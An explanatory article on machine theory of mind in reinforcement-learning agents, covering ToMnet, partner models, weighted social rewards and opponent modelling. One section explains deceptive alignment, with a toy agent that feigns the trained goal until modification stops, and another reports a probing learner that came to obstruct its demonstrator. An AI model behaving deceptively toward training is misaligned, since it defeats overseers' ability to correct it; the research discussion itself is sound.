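# Machine theory of mind and partner modelling in reinforcement-learning agents

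## Modelling another agent's goals and sharing them

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute goals, beliefs and intentions to others and to predict their behaviour from them. The term comes from research on chimpanzees in the 1970s, and psychologists now use it mostly of children and adults. Machine theory of mind is the same ability in an artificial system. Much of the work on it concerns reinforcement-learning agents, which are programs that learn by trial and error to collect as much reward as they can. These agents often share their surroundings with somebody else: an opponent at a card table, a teammate in a video game, a person in a kitchen. An agent in that position can do better if it has a partner model, meaning information about another agent's actions, skill, goals or preferences. (The "partner" may just as well be an opponent.)

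An agent can model another agent's goals without sharing them, as a chess player does when studying an opponent's plans in order to defeat them. When an agent models another's preferences because doing so raises its own score, that is instrumental modelling. Value uptake is a change by which another agent's preferences become part of the modeller's own objective, the quantity its behaviour is directed at maximising, and guide its behaviour even when serving them brings no other reward. This definition concerns only the role a preference plays in choice, so an agent could meet it without feeling anything or being conscious.

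### Policies, rewards and games

The usual model of a single learner is the Markov decision process. When the agent takes an action $a$ in state $s$, a transition rule $P(s' \mid s,a)$ gives the probability of each possible next state $s'$, and a reward function returns a number. A policy gives the probability that the agent will take each action in each state. The value of a policy is the average total reward it brings, with later rewards counting for less. The aim of training is to find a policy with high value.

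With several agents, a Markov decision process becomes a stochastic game. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, compares the two definitions symbol by symbol and finds only two differences. In a stochastic game, the next state depends on all the agents' actions, and each agent receives its own reward. The game is zero-sum if one agent's gain is always the other's loss, and shared-reward if all agents receive the same reward. General-sum games fall between these two, with agents whose interests partly overlap and partly conflict.

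An agent can share another agent's goals without having a theory of mind, and vice versa. *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* (Cuzzolin, 2026) defines the problem as learning a mapping from agents and their environments to models, where each model turns a scene into a set of "insights" about the agent in it, such as its intention, likely next decision or emotional state. The definition does not include the observer's own objective. An observer that satisfies it could use the insights to help or to cheat, or do nothing with them, like ToMnet, a network that learns only to predict the agents it watches.

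A reinforcement-learning agent also uses its model of other agents to decide how to act. In Cuzzolin's description, it predicts how its surroundings will develop, acts partly on that prediction, receives a reward or a penalty, and uses that feedback to improve its model of the others. Because the feedback is the agent's own reward, it favours improvements to the model that help the agent earn more reward.

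### The partner as part of the environment

Suppose the partner's policy does not change. In state $s$ it takes action $b$ with probability $\pi_{\text{partner}}(b \mid s)$. The agent controls only its own action, and from where it stands the partner's choice is one more source of chance, like a slippery floor. Averaging over that choice gives a new transition rule:

$$P'(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_b \pi_{\text{partner}}(b \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s,a,b)$$

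The agent's reward averages out in the same way, leaving an ordinary single-agent problem. Garrido-Merchán states that the optimal policy for this reduced problem is a best response, the policy that earns the agent the most given how the others behave. Researchers use this reduction in practice. For example, *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) describes a training method that holds the opponents' policies fixed, treats their behaviour as part of the environment and solves the resulting single-agent problem.

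The formula contains the partner's policy but not its reward. Suppose one partner goes to the onions because it prefers them, another because it was ordered to, and a third because a bad wheel only lets it turn towards them. If all three move alike, they produce the same $P'$ and have the same best response. A partner's preferences therefore matter to a reward-maximising agent only through the partner's behaviour, unless the agent's own objective includes them.

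Garrido-Merchán gives an example in which an agent models its partner perfectly without sharing its goals. The two play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets 0. The partner plays tit-for-tat, which copies the agent's last move. With a discount factor of 0.6, the agent's best response is to alternate. It defects when tit-for-tat is about to cooperate, and cooperates when tit-for-tat is about to defect, so that the partner cooperates again in the next round. Starting from a cooperative partner, alternating gives the agent a discounted return of 7.81, compared with 7.5 for steady cooperation. Half of the agent's moves look conciliatory, but it ignores the partner's payoff when choosing them.

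The reduction has limits. A partner may have a memory that the agent cannot see, so the agent has to infer the hidden part from the partner's behaviour. A goal can play the same role as a hidden memory. This is one reason a pure reward-maximiser might represent preferences, because knowing a partner's goal helps it predict the partner's moves in a kitchen where the two have never met. A partner may also be learning, in which case $P'$ shifts during training and the guarantee no longer holds. Garrido-Merchán points out that this happens in every run where the agents learn simultaneously. One standard remedy is to model the other agents explicitly and treat their parameters as part of the state. This gives the agent a richer partner model, but it still uses the partner's preferences only to predict what the partner will do.

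### What a partner model is worth

In a simple example, an agent and its partner cook in a kitchen with a tomato station and an onion station. The partner is equally likely to go to either one. The agent must also choose a station, and it earns 10 points at the free station and 4 at the occupied one. Without a partner model it can only guess, so its expected score is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7. With a perfect model it always picks the free station and scores 10, so the model raises its expected score by 3 points.

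Decision theorists call this the value of information. *Agent Incentives* (2021) gives a formal test for it, which adds the variable to what the decision-maker can observe and checks whether the decision-maker can then do better. According to *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019), an agent that would benefit from knowing a variable it can't observe may end up partly inferring it from what it does observe. In the kitchen, the partner's first two steps might be enough for the agent to make that inference.

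The agent's rewards can change while the partner stays the same. If both stations give a reward of 10 whether or not they are occupied, the agent scores 10 with or without a model, so training on this reward does not favour building one. In another case, the agent earns 10 for blocking the partner, by taking the station it is heading for, and 4 for yielding, by taking the other. Guessing again averages 7 and a perfect model brings 10. The model is again worth 3, but the agent now uses it against the partner.

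| Agent's payoffs | Score by guessing | Score with a perfect model | Worth of the model | What the agent does with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 at the free station, 4 at the occupied one | 7 | 10 | 3 | Keeps clear of the partner |
| 10 at either station | 10 | 10 | 0 | Nothing |
| 10 for blocking, 4 for yielding | 7 | 10 | 3 | Blocks the partner every time |

The partner model could be identical in all three kitchens. If a researcher finds the partner's destination represented inside an agent, this suggests that the destination was useful to know, but it doesn't show whether the agent uses that information to help or hinder the partner.

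### A weight on the partner's reward

The agent in the blocking kitchen changes its ways only if its objective changes. The simplest way to write concern for a partner into an objective is a weighted sum:

$$U = R_{\text{self}} + w\,R_{\text{partner}}$$

*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) takes a sum of this form from social psychology, where it is called social value orientation. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) also describes agents that maximise their own reward plus a social term. With two players, the weight is the same as the "altruism level" in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2025). At a level of −1 the agent values the other's loss as much as its own gain, at 0 it ignores the other, and at 1 it counts both payoffs equally.

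If the partner receives 5 when the agent yields and 0 when the agent blocks it, then blocking is worth 10 to the agent and yielding is worth 4 + 5*w*, where *w* is the weight the agent gives the partner's reward. The agent therefore yields only when *w* exceeds 1.2, though its model of the partner is the same above and below that threshold.

The threshold is above 1. At *w* = 1 the agent values its partner's reward as much as its own, but it still blocks, because blocking gives the pair a total reward of 10 and giving way only 9. Blocking therefore doesn't prove that the agent gives its partner's reward no weight. Nor does staying out of the partner's way prove that the agent values that reward, since an agent with *w* = 0 does so perfectly in the kitchen where the free station gives the highest reward. Villin and Dimitrakakis warn more generally that the same behaviour can come from a desire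 to help, to harm or to manipulate. They propose observing each agent in several different groups, because a candidate reward that explains its behaviour in one group may fail to explain it in another.

The value of the partner model does not identify the weight *w* either. In the blocking kitchen, the model is worth 3, measured in *U*, when *w* is 0. It is worth nothing when *w* is 1.2, because the agent is indifferent between the stations, and 3 again when *w* is 2.4, where the agent uses it to stay out of the partner's way.

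The simulated agents in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (Albarracin, Pae and colleagues, 2026) use one module to predict a partner's next move from the history of play and a separate parameter to set how much the partner's payoff counts. They plan by active inference, a framework from neuroscience, and are not trained by reinforcement learning. In this set-up, active inference amounts to weighing expected payoffs. Pairs of agents with the full prediction module and no weight on the partner's payoff had a mutual cooperation rate of 0.00 over 100 rounds of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. With the same module and a weight of 0.6 on the partner's payoff against 0.4 on their own (*w* = 1.5), the rate was 0.95.

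The zero is less informative than it looks because these agents planned only one move ahead. In a single round, defection earns more whatever the partner does, so a selfish agent had no use for its forecast. A forecast was useful in the kitchen where both stations give a reward of 10. The agent with the 0.6 weight illustrates concern better when its partner always defects. Albarracin and colleagues report that it predicted the defections almost perfectly and kept cooperating, earning 0 per round while the partner earned 5. Its cooperation benefited only the partner, so self-interest can't explain it. The researchers set the weight by hand, though, so the experiment shows that an agent can predict its partner with or without concern for the partner's payoff, but doesn't test whether concern can develop from prediction.

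Cooperation can also rise without any change in the weight. When the same team kept the weight at 0.3 but had an agent plan two moves ahead instead of one, its rate of cooperation with tit-for-tat rose from 47% to 95%, because the agent now took into account the benefit of its partner cooperating in return.

### Internalising an objective and modelling it

A weight like *w* is easy to find when a programmer has written it into the code, but nobody writes the objective into a trained neural network. The designers choose a reward, and training adjusts the network until the reward is high. The network's behaviour may end up directed at something slightly different from that reward.

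*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) therefore distinguishes what a system is optimised to do from what it optimises for, if anything. A bottle cap is designed to keep water in, but it pursues no goal. Some networks, however, may themselves search for actions that score well by some internal criterion. The paper calls the criterion used in training the base objective and the network's internal one the mesa-objective. Its toy example is an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent may learn to go to doors or to red things, and training does not distinguish the two. The difference would show in a maze with blue doors and some other objects that are red. The same caution applies to *U*. Rewarding an agent for its partner's success makes that success more likely to become part of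 the agent's objective, but does not guarantee it.

Information about the base objective can enter a network in two ways. In internalisation, training changes the network's own objective until it matches the base objective. In modelling, the network learns the information as part of its knowledge of the world, like the position of the walls, and its own objective can stay the same. Hubinger and colleagues use this distinction to derive three possible outcomes of long training.

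An internally aligned network has the base objective built into its own objective. A corrigibly aligned network pursues whatever its model represents the base objective to be, so correcting the model corrects the behaviour. A deceptively aligned network also has a good model of the base objective, but it pursues that objective only because training would change it if it scored poorly. Suppose an agent's objective is to reach corner B of a grid as often as possible over five rounds, while training rewards corner A and can modify the agent only after the first and second rounds. If the agent goes to B immediately, training alters it and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A twice and then to B, it reaches B three times.

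*Does SGD Produce Deceptive Alignment?* uses an analogy credited to Buck Shlegeris to distinguish the three outcomes. Jesus is internally aligned, Martin Luther, who takes his direction from the Bible, is corrigibly aligned, and Blaise Pascal, who reasoned that belief in God was the prudent bet, is deceptively aligned. The paper argues that stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, favours deceptive alignment.

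The distinction Hubinger and colleagues drew also applies to a partner's preferences, although they were writing about the objective used in training, which includes those preferences only if the designers put them there. Suppose three agents all yield to their partner in the blocking kitchen, and the partner's preferences then change so that it does better with company at its station. An agent that has internalised "leave the partner free" keeps its distance. An agent whose objective points to its model of what the partner prefers comes over as soon as its model reflects the change. An agent that yielded for some other payoff, such as a bonus for avoiding collisions, keeps doing whatever earns the bonus.

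Value uptake includes both internalising the partner's preference and pointing to a model of it. An agent that yields to its partner for the bonus is doing instrumental modelling, even if its model is accurate and its behaviour considerate. This is not deceptive alignment, which requires an objective that extends beyond the next training update, some understanding of what training selects for, and an expectation that the threat of modification will end. A cook can block its partner for 10 points without meeting any of these conditions.

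## Networks that learn to predict agents by watching them

Observers like ToMnet, which only predict the agents they watch, show how much a network can learn about another agent's goals from prediction alone.

### Hand-built models

Early systems for predicting agents relied on a model of the agent that researchers wrote by hand. In inverse reinforcement learning, the researcher assumes that the agent acts, with occasional errors, to maximise a reward, and an algorithm searches for the reward function that best explains the recorded behaviour. Bayesian theory of mind also models the agent's beliefs, and explains an action by the beliefs and desires that would make it sensible.

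If the only unknown is the agent's goal $g$, Bayes' rule gives the probability of each goal after a series of steps:

$$P(g \mid \text{steps}) \propto P(g)\prod_t P(\text{step}_t \mid \text{position}_t, g)$$

The researcher has to supply the last factor. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule for one of its comparison models that makes a step exponentially less likely the farther it leaves the agent from the goal. Suppose a cook stands in the middle of a corridor, with onions at the left end and tomatoes at the right. If each extra square of distance divides the probability by *e* (about 2.7), a cook heading for the onions steps left with probability 0.88, and one heading for the tomatoes with probability 0.12. If both goals are equally likely at first, one step to the left raises the probability that the cook is heading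 for the onions to 0.88, and a second raises it to 0.98.

Bayesian theory of mind represents an agent's goal as an explicit variable, so a researcher can change it and compute what the agent would do instead. But Doering and colleagues point out that someone has to specify how the world works and how agents choose, and that the predictions can get worse when real behaviour breaks those assumptions. Cuzzolin describes the approach as still the mainstream way to handle uncertainty about mental states.

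### How ToMnet works

In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) replaced the hand-written model with ToMnet, a neural network that learns from examples how agents behave. The agents operate in 11-by-11 grids with walls and coloured objects. At each step an agent moves one square or stays put, and it consumes an object by moving onto it. ToMnet receives the whole grid and every action as input, but not the agent's reward function, policy or identity.

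ToMnet trains on a series of agents. For each one, it receives records of a few past episodes of the agent's behaviour, sometimes with the beginning of a new episode, and predicts what comes next. This is a form of meta-learning, or learning to learn, because the network gets better at predicting a new agent's behaviour from a few observations.

ToMnet has three parts. The character net turns each past episode into a short list of numbers and adds the lists together to form the character embedding, which had two or eight numbers in these experiments. The mental-state net uses the current episode so far to produce a second embedding, for things that change from moment to moment. The prediction net takes both embeddings and the current state of the grid, and predicts the agent's next action, which objects it will consume by the end of the episode, and its successor representation. The successor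 representation is a map of the squares the agent will probably occupy, with later visits counting for less.

The training loss gives the three prediction errors equal weight:

$$L = -\log \hat\pi(a) \;-\; \sum_k \log \hat p(c_k) \;-\; \sum_{\gamma}\sum_s SR_\gamma(s)\log \widehat{SR}_\gamma(s)$$

Here $a$ is the action the agent took, $c_k$ records whether it consumed object $k$, and $SR_\gamma(s)$ is its share of visits to square $s$ at discount factor $\gamma$. Hats mark ToMnet's predictions of these values. The three parts train together on this sum, so information about an agent's character enters the embedding only if it reduces prediction error. Rabinowitz and colleagues call the network's weights its general theory of mind, since they encode what the training agents have in common, while the embeddings encode how each agent differs from the others.

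### Random agents and goal-seekers

The agents in the first experiment had no goals. Each chose among five actions with fixed probabilities, wherever it was. The researchers drew these probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over lists of numbers that sum to one. Its parameter α controls how evenly the probabilities are spread. At α = 0.01 almost every agent repeats a single action, while at α = 3 most agents mix their actions. For each value of α, the team trained a ToMnet on 1,000 agents and showed it between zero and ten single moves by an agent before asking for a prediction.

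This problem has an exact solution. If an agent has taken an action $n$ times in $N$ observed moves, the best estimate of the probability that it takes that action next is $(n + \alpha)/(N + 5\alpha)$. After one move to the left, the estimated probability of another is 0.96 at α = 0.01, but only 0.25 at α = 3, not much above the 0.20 of a random guess. ToMnet's predictions came close to the optimum without it being given the formula. Its character embedding sorted the agents by their most frequent action, a habit that served no goal.

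The next experiment used goal-seeking agents in grids with four objects. Each agent had its own reward function, with nearly all the reward on one object, and received a penalty of 0.01 for each step and 0.05 for walking into a wall. The agents planned their routes with value iteration, an algorithm that computes the best action for every square. Given a record of an agent's behaviour in one grid, ToMnet predicted what it would do in another with different walls and object positions, and the predictions resembled the agent's actual behaviour. In a harder version, ToMnet received only a single move from each of up to ten earlier grids, and its predictions improved with each additional move. When walls shut an agent in with an object it did not prefer, ToMnet predicted that the agent would consume it anyway. Doing so ends the episode and avoids the penalty for further moves.

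The researchers then raised the penalty for moving to 0.5 for a fifth of the agents, which therefore usually went for the nearest object. ToMnet's predictions reflected that a long path to an object is better evidence of a preference than a short one. After seeing an agent take a long path to the orange object, it predicted that the agent would go for orange from any starting point. After seeing an agent take a short path to the green object, it mostly predicted that the agent would go for whichever object was close.

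### Trained agents and false beliefs

For the third experiment the agents were themselves neural networks that had learned by reinforcement. They earned a reward for reaching a subgoal, and another for then consuming one preferred object. Some were blind and received only their last action and reward. Others saw the 5 by 5 squares around them but had no memory, and a third species had both sight and memory. With three species, four preferred objects and ten training runs of each species, the team had 120 agents for training ToMnet, and it made another 120 for testing. (The variety is smaller than these numbers suggest. Each group contains only 30 separately trained networks, because the researchers created the different preferences by switching the object types in a network's input.)

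Rabinowitz and colleagues removed parts of ToMnet to find out what each contributed. They also gave the prediction net the wrong agent's embedding, by shuffling embeddings between agents. These are the losses on the 120 test agents, where lower is better:

| Version of ToMnet | Next action | Objects consumed | Squares visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither character nor mental-state net | 1.12 | 0.36 | 2.53 |
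| Character net only | 0.86 | 0.16 | 2.21 |
| Mental-state net only | 0.98 | 0.30 | 2.29 |
| Both nets | 0.73 | 0.14 | 2.04 |
| Both nets, character embeddings shuffled | 1.69 | 0.78 | 3.19 |
| Both nets, mental-state embeddings shuffled | 1.20 | 0.23 | 2.33 |

ToMnet predicts which objects an agent will consume far worse when it is given another agent's character embedding than when it is given no embedding. The prediction net evidently relies on the character embedding for this task, and much less on the mental-state embedding, so the character embedding probably contains most of the information about what an agent prefers.

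The team also adapted the Sally-Anne test, a classic test of whether children understand false beliefs. Sally puts a toy in her basket and leaves, and Anne then moves it to a box. The child has to say where Sally will look for it. A child who answers "in the basket" is predicting from what Sally believes rather than from where the toy is.

In the grid version, the four objects had a one in ten chance of swapping places when the agent reached its subgoal. An agent with a 5 by 5 view could see a change only up to two squares away, while ToMnet's input included every swap. The researchers trained ToMnet on 40 agents with sight and memory, and tested it on 40 others. They then built scenes in which an agent passed its preferred object, went on to the subgoal and would normally turn back for the object. The agent became much less likely to turn back if it could see the object move, but returned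 to the old spot as before if it could not. ToMnet predicted both patterns. Across a wider set of mazes, however, its predictions did not change sharply at the edge of the agent's view, and it predicted that distant swaps would have some effect.

ToMnet did about as well when its training data contained no swaps. Rabinowitz and colleagues call this their most surprising result, but they warn against crediting it to anything special in the architecture. A network could learn that an agent's next move depends on what has been near it on its path, not on what is happening across the grid. Learning this is a large part of predicting an agent with a false belief, and it may not require a separate representation of the belief.

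ToMnet had no output for beliefs in that experiment, so the researchers added beliefs to its prediction targets. They had trained the agents to report their beliefs about each object's location, as a probability for each of the 121 squares and one for the object being absent. ToMnet learned to predict these reports from behaviour alone, and its predictions reflected that agents with a narrower view hold more false beliefs. However, the agents' reports do not drive their actions, and the method needs access to those reports during training. Rabinowitz and colleagues expect this requirement not to be met in the real world, where people reveal much less of what they believe.

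### Goals or regularities of behaviour

When the researchers limited the character embedding to two numbers, the embeddings of goal-seeking agents clustered by preferred object. This happened even when ToMnet had learned to predict only the next action. ToMnet does not output a reward function, and its loss does not require one.

The agents differed in little except their preferred object, which shaped their route through every new grid, so with two numbers to describe an agent, ToMnet could best reduce its loss by storing that object. The reinforcement-learning agents differed in more ways, and their eight-number embedding had no structure that the researchers could make out. After the researchers penalised the amount of information it carried, two of the numbers encoded the species, two encoded the preferred object, and four went unused. The penalised embedding also split the sighted agents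 without memory into two groups that the researchers had not known about, one following walls by the left-hand rule and the other by the right-hand rule. ToMnet therefore stores an agent's preferences and its habits of movement in the same way.

When the means of reaching an object change, an agent with that object as its goal moves differently to reach it, rather than repeating its old movements out of habit. ToMnet passes a test of this distinction, since it predicts which object an agent will choose in a grid the network has never seen. The test is easy, though, because the objects' positions were random throughout training, so remembering a favourite location would never have helped.

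Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues (2021) present a harder test in *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)*. In eight videos, an agent goes to the same one of two objects, which is always in roughly the same place. The objects then swap places. An observer that attributes a goal to the agent should expect it to go to the same object in its new place. Infants of five and nine months seem to expect this. In the experiment that inspired the task, they looked longer when a hand reached to the familiar side for a different toy.

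The researchers tested three networks that borrow ToMnet's idea of a character embedding and had learned from videos in which agents consistently chose one object over another. The score is the share of cases in which a network rated the goal-directed outcome as less surprising than the other one, so guessing gives 50%. Two networks scored 48.3% and 47.6%, and tended to predict that the agent would go to the closer object. The third scored 26.3%, well below chance, because it had encoded a favourite place instead of a favourite object. On average, the three networks scored between 82% and 89% at predicting efficient routes.

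Gandhi and colleagues suggest that the longer journeys in the test may have confused the networks that read the videos step by step, since the two objects in the training videos were always close to the agent. None of the three was ToMnet itself, but these networks had evidence of preferences in their training and still relied on simpler cues when the situation changed. Together with ToMnet's success, this suggests that a predictor acquires something like a goal representation when its training data rule out shortcuts, and may well not do so otherwise. *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind (2022)* returns to the hand-built approach for the same tasks and builds separate agents and trials into the model's structure.

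Another limit is that ToMnet represents a preference only as far as it shows in behaviour. Its blind agents were each trained with a reward for one particular object, but they cannot see objects and so cannot express the preference. Their embeddings contain nothing about each agent's preferred object. ToMnet would give the same embedding to the three partners who go to the onions out of preference, under orders or because of a bad wheel, at least until something made them behave differently.

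It is fair to say that ToMnet represents an agent's goal if "goal" means a stable fact about the agent that predicts where it will go when the route changes. The experiments don't show that ToMnet represents the agent's reason for going there, which is another sense of the word.

### A predictor with no stake

ToMnet takes no actions. *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents (2019)* lists this among ToMnet's limitations, along with its supervised training and complete view of the grid. Rabinowitz and colleagues leave it to future research to put ToMnet inside agents that act.

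The loss also scores predictions of an agent's success and failure in the same way. If ToMnet gives a probability of 0.9 to an agent reaching its preferred object, and the agent reaches it, the loss for that prediction is −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. The loss is the same if ToMnet gives 0.9 to the agent missing the object and the agent misses it. The preference is in the embedding because it lowers prediction error. This is instrumental modelling only in a very thin sense, since the predictions don't improve anyone's payoff until someone uses them.

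*Learning Theory of Mind via Dynamic Traits Attribution* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) presents Trait-ToM, a network that uses an actor's past behaviour to set some of the weights of its prediction net, whereas ToMnet only gives that net an extra input. Trait-ToM also learns directly from labels for each actor's preferred colour and current intention, such as finding an object or picking it up. The 32 kinds of actor searched for a key and a door in their preferred colour. For actors that searched by forming and testing guesses, Trait-ToM identified the current intention 82% of the time, compared with 76% for ToMnet.

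The researchers then attached the predictors to an assistant. The actor saw the door and went to collect the key, but the door moved in the meantime. One version of the assistant followed a fixed procedure. It predicted the actor's goal and next action, computed the best action for that goal, and recommended that action if it differed from the predicted one. Another version learned when to help through reinforcement learning, with the predictions as inputs and a penalty each time it helped. The actor always followed the advice, and it succeeded more often with an assistant than alone. The learned assistant did better with Trait-ToM than with ToMnet while giving less help.

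Training the assistant did not change the predictor. The helpfulness comes from the procedure in one case and from the assistant's reward in the other. As in the kitchens, the same predictions could be used just as well to block the actor.

### Rewards for modelling itself

An acting agent can also receive a reward for the partner model itself. This looks closer to taking an interest in the other agent, so it matters exactly what the agent is rewarded for.

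Shu, Xiong and colleagues (2018), in *Interactive Agent Modeling by Learning to Probe*, trained a learner to study a demonstrator by interfering with it. The learner has a network that summarises the demonstrator's behaviour up to time $t$ in a list of numbers, $m^t$, and uses the summary to predict the demonstrator's next action. This part trains on prediction error, like ToMnet. The learner's own actions train by reinforcement, and its only reward is the amount by which the summary changes:

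$$r^t = \lVert m^t - m^{t-1} \rVert^2$$

The learner earns more reward when the demonstrator does something that changes the summary. The researchers did not use this reward to train the summarising network, so the learner could not earn it by making the summary more erratic.

In the simplest task, the demonstrator tries to cross a room through a gap in a wall. A passive observer sees the same path every time, but the learner can remove a block to see whether the demonstrator takes the new gap. The other tasks were a maze with locked doors, a construction job and sorting numbers. Training used a single layout or list of numbers, and the tests used new ones. The learner carried out the tasks by imitating its model of the demonstrator. With probing, it succeeded in 71% of new rooms, 36% of new mazes, 43% of construction jobs and 82% of sorting problems, compared with 11%, 0%, 12% and 0% for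 a passive model in the style of ToMnet.

The learner also began to get in the demonstrator's way. In the maze it first learned to place one door in the demonstrator's path and then two, timed so that the demonstrator had to go back and forth for tools. Later it blocked the demonstrator for a while just before the last door. The demonstrator finished its task within the time limit less and less often. Shu and colleagues had given the learner no adversarial goal. They attribute the obstruction to the reward, because a demonstrator that has to keep changing its plan produces more change in the summary. The set-up may also have encouraged obstruction, because the episode and the learner's reward both ended when the demonstrator finished.

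Afterwards the researchers froze the summarising network and used it to train new policies for the construction task. In the cooperative version, the learner lost 0.05 for every step the demonstrator took and gained 1 when the demonstrator reached its goal. The competitive version reversed the signs of these rewards. The model obtained by probing improved the learner's results in both versions.

Oguntola, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, reward accurate predictions instead. Their agents receive

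$$r = r_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, r_{\text{ToM}},$$

where $r_{\text{ToM}}$ is the negative of the agent's error in predicting what the other agents believe. The aim is for agents to learn to predict others' beliefs, and also to seek out situations in which those beliefs are predictable.

The test was a game of deception with two landmarks, one of which was the target. Two "good" agents scored by having one of them close to the target while an adversary stayed far away. They could observe a weighted sum of their distances to the target, but the adversary could only watch how they moved. The agents had beliefs about which landmark was the target and how much weight each good agent's distance carried. Whichever side received the extra reward scored higher, and the other side scored lower. Without it, the good agents averaged 2.21 and the adversary −15.17. The averages were 2.76 and −17.78 when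 the good agents received it, and 1.64 and −14.01 when the adversary did. These results are preliminary and come from one simple game with five training runs per condition.

Neither reward includes a term for whether the modelled agent achieves its goal. A reward for modelling adds to the agent's own reward and leaves *w*, the weight on its partner's reward, at zero. It can even give an agent an incentive to frustrate the preference it models. For example, an agent that earned a point for each correct guess about a cook's destination could block the tomato station and then score every time by guessing "onions".

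### The successors of ToMnet in 2026

Much recent work on machine theory of mind uses language models. *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI (2026)*, a review, lists ToMnet alongside newer methods, most of which use language models. Other work still learns from movement. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination (2026)* adds a ToMnet-style network to an agent that plays Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. The network learns from labels taken from the game, such as whether the partner intends to pick up an onion.

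In *HiVAE*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) moved goal prediction from small grids to a map of a real campus with 3,185 locations. They simulated 100 pedestrians with different favourite destinations, each making 1,000 trips by the shortest route. HiVAE has three layers of internal variables, named after beliefs, desires and intentions. It trains on the true destinations, with extra loss terms for reconstructing its inputs and regularising the internal variables. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the sum of the squared errors in the predicted probabilities, where 0 is perfect. With a quarter of the path visible, HiVAE scored 0.10, ToMnet 0.86 and a Bayesian model 0.96.

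HiVAE's layers are named for mental states, but the HiVAE paper states that nothing ties them to actual mental states. The simulated pedestrians differed in their preferences but, as the paper describes the simulation, had no false beliefs for a belief layer to pick up. HiVAE's score also hardly changed between 25% and 95% of the path, while the Bayesian model's error fell by more than half. Predicting a destination well is therefore weak evidence about the kind of representation a model uses.

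*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* describes a network that estimates the desires and beliefs of simulated pedestrians and uses them to predict where each one will go. The pedestrians choose among 24 places in six categories, such as getting food or attending class. All the places are open, but a pedestrian may wrongly believe that some are closed. The network learns from the simulator's records of each pedestrian's desires, beliefs and destination. The part that predicts the destination receives only the estimated desires, the estimated beliefs and the current path. A researcher can therefore edit an estimated desire or belief and see whether the prediction changes as it should.

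Editing a pedestrian's estimated desires changed the model's predictions much more than editing the estimated beliefs. When Doering and colleagues replaced the desires with a hand-made profile for another category, the predicted probability of going somewhere in that category rose by 0.34 on average. Editing beliefs by marking the true destination as closed lowered its probability by only 0.015 for familiar pedestrians and 0.024 for new ones, and the result for familiar pedestrians became borderline once the researchers allowed for repeated trips by the same pedestrian. Removing the belief part of the model altogether changed the accuracy of destination predictions by less than one percentage point.

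The team also put the simulated pedestrians into the edited states and let them choose again. The network's top prediction matched the new choice in 6% to 22% of cases, and its top five predictions included the choice in 33% to 47%. This is better than chance, but the network is far from reliable at predicting what somebody would do with different desires or beliefs.

These edits are stronger evidence of a goal representation than the clusters in ToMnet's embedding, because they show that changing a variable trained to represent desire shifts the predicted behaviour in the right direction. However, they depend on labels that exist only in a simulator. Doering and colleagues note that without such labels, nobody could tell whether a network had inferred a mental state or learned something correlated with it. Such a model could help a robot assist people by estimating where they want to go,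 but Doering and colleagues also warn that a state or company could apply it to people's movement records to predict dissent or illness without their consent.

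## Opponent models trained to win games

ToMnet only observes other agents, so it gets no reward from its predictions. An agent playing a game can use the same kind of prediction to score points, usually at its opponent's expense.

### The modelling loop

An agent that models its opponent repeats a cycle. It observes some play, estimates the opponent's policy or type, works out a best response to that estimate, acts, and updates the estimate with what happens next. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, write the cycle as two functions:

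$$\hat\pi_{\text{opp}} = m(h_t), \qquad a_t \sim \pi_{\text{br}}(\cdot \mid \hat\pi_{\text{opp}}, h_t)$$

The function $m$ estimates the opponent's policy from the history of play $h_t$, and the best-response policy $\pi_{\text{br}}$ uses this estimate and the history to choose the next action $a_t$.

The loop is useful when opponents differ or change, because an agent that faces only one fixed opponent can treat it as part of the environment. Lin and colleagues point out two difficulties. If the opponent is still learning, its old moves come from a policy it no longer follows. The opponent may also be modelling the agent, so a complete model of the opponent would have to include its model of the agent, and so on without end. Most of the experiments below avoid both problems by using opponents with fixed policies.

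### A separate network for the opponent

He, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2016), in *Opponent Modeling in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added an opponent network to Q-learning. In Q-learning, a network estimates the total reward that will follow each possible action, and the agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. Their system, DRON, has one network for the state of the game and another for the opponent's record, such as how often it has approached or avoided the agent. In one version, DRON simply joins the outputs of the two networks before estimating the values. In another, several "expert" networks estimate the values from the state, and the opponent network decides how much each expert counts:

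$$Q(s,a) = \sum_i g_i\,Q_i(s,a)$$

The weights $g_i$ sum to one, and each expert can specialise in one kind of opponent. In the basic design, both networks train only on the error in the estimated reward. The opponent network therefore learns to tell two opponents apart only if they require different responses.

The first test was a simple football game on a grid, against an opponent that chose at random before each game whether to attack or defend. A Q-learner trained only against the defender averaged 0.50 against it, but −0.27 against the attacker. Against the attacker, an ordinary Q-learner trained against both scored 0.81, DRON with experts scored 0.87, and a specialist trained only against the attacker scored 0.90. All of them did about equally well against the defender.

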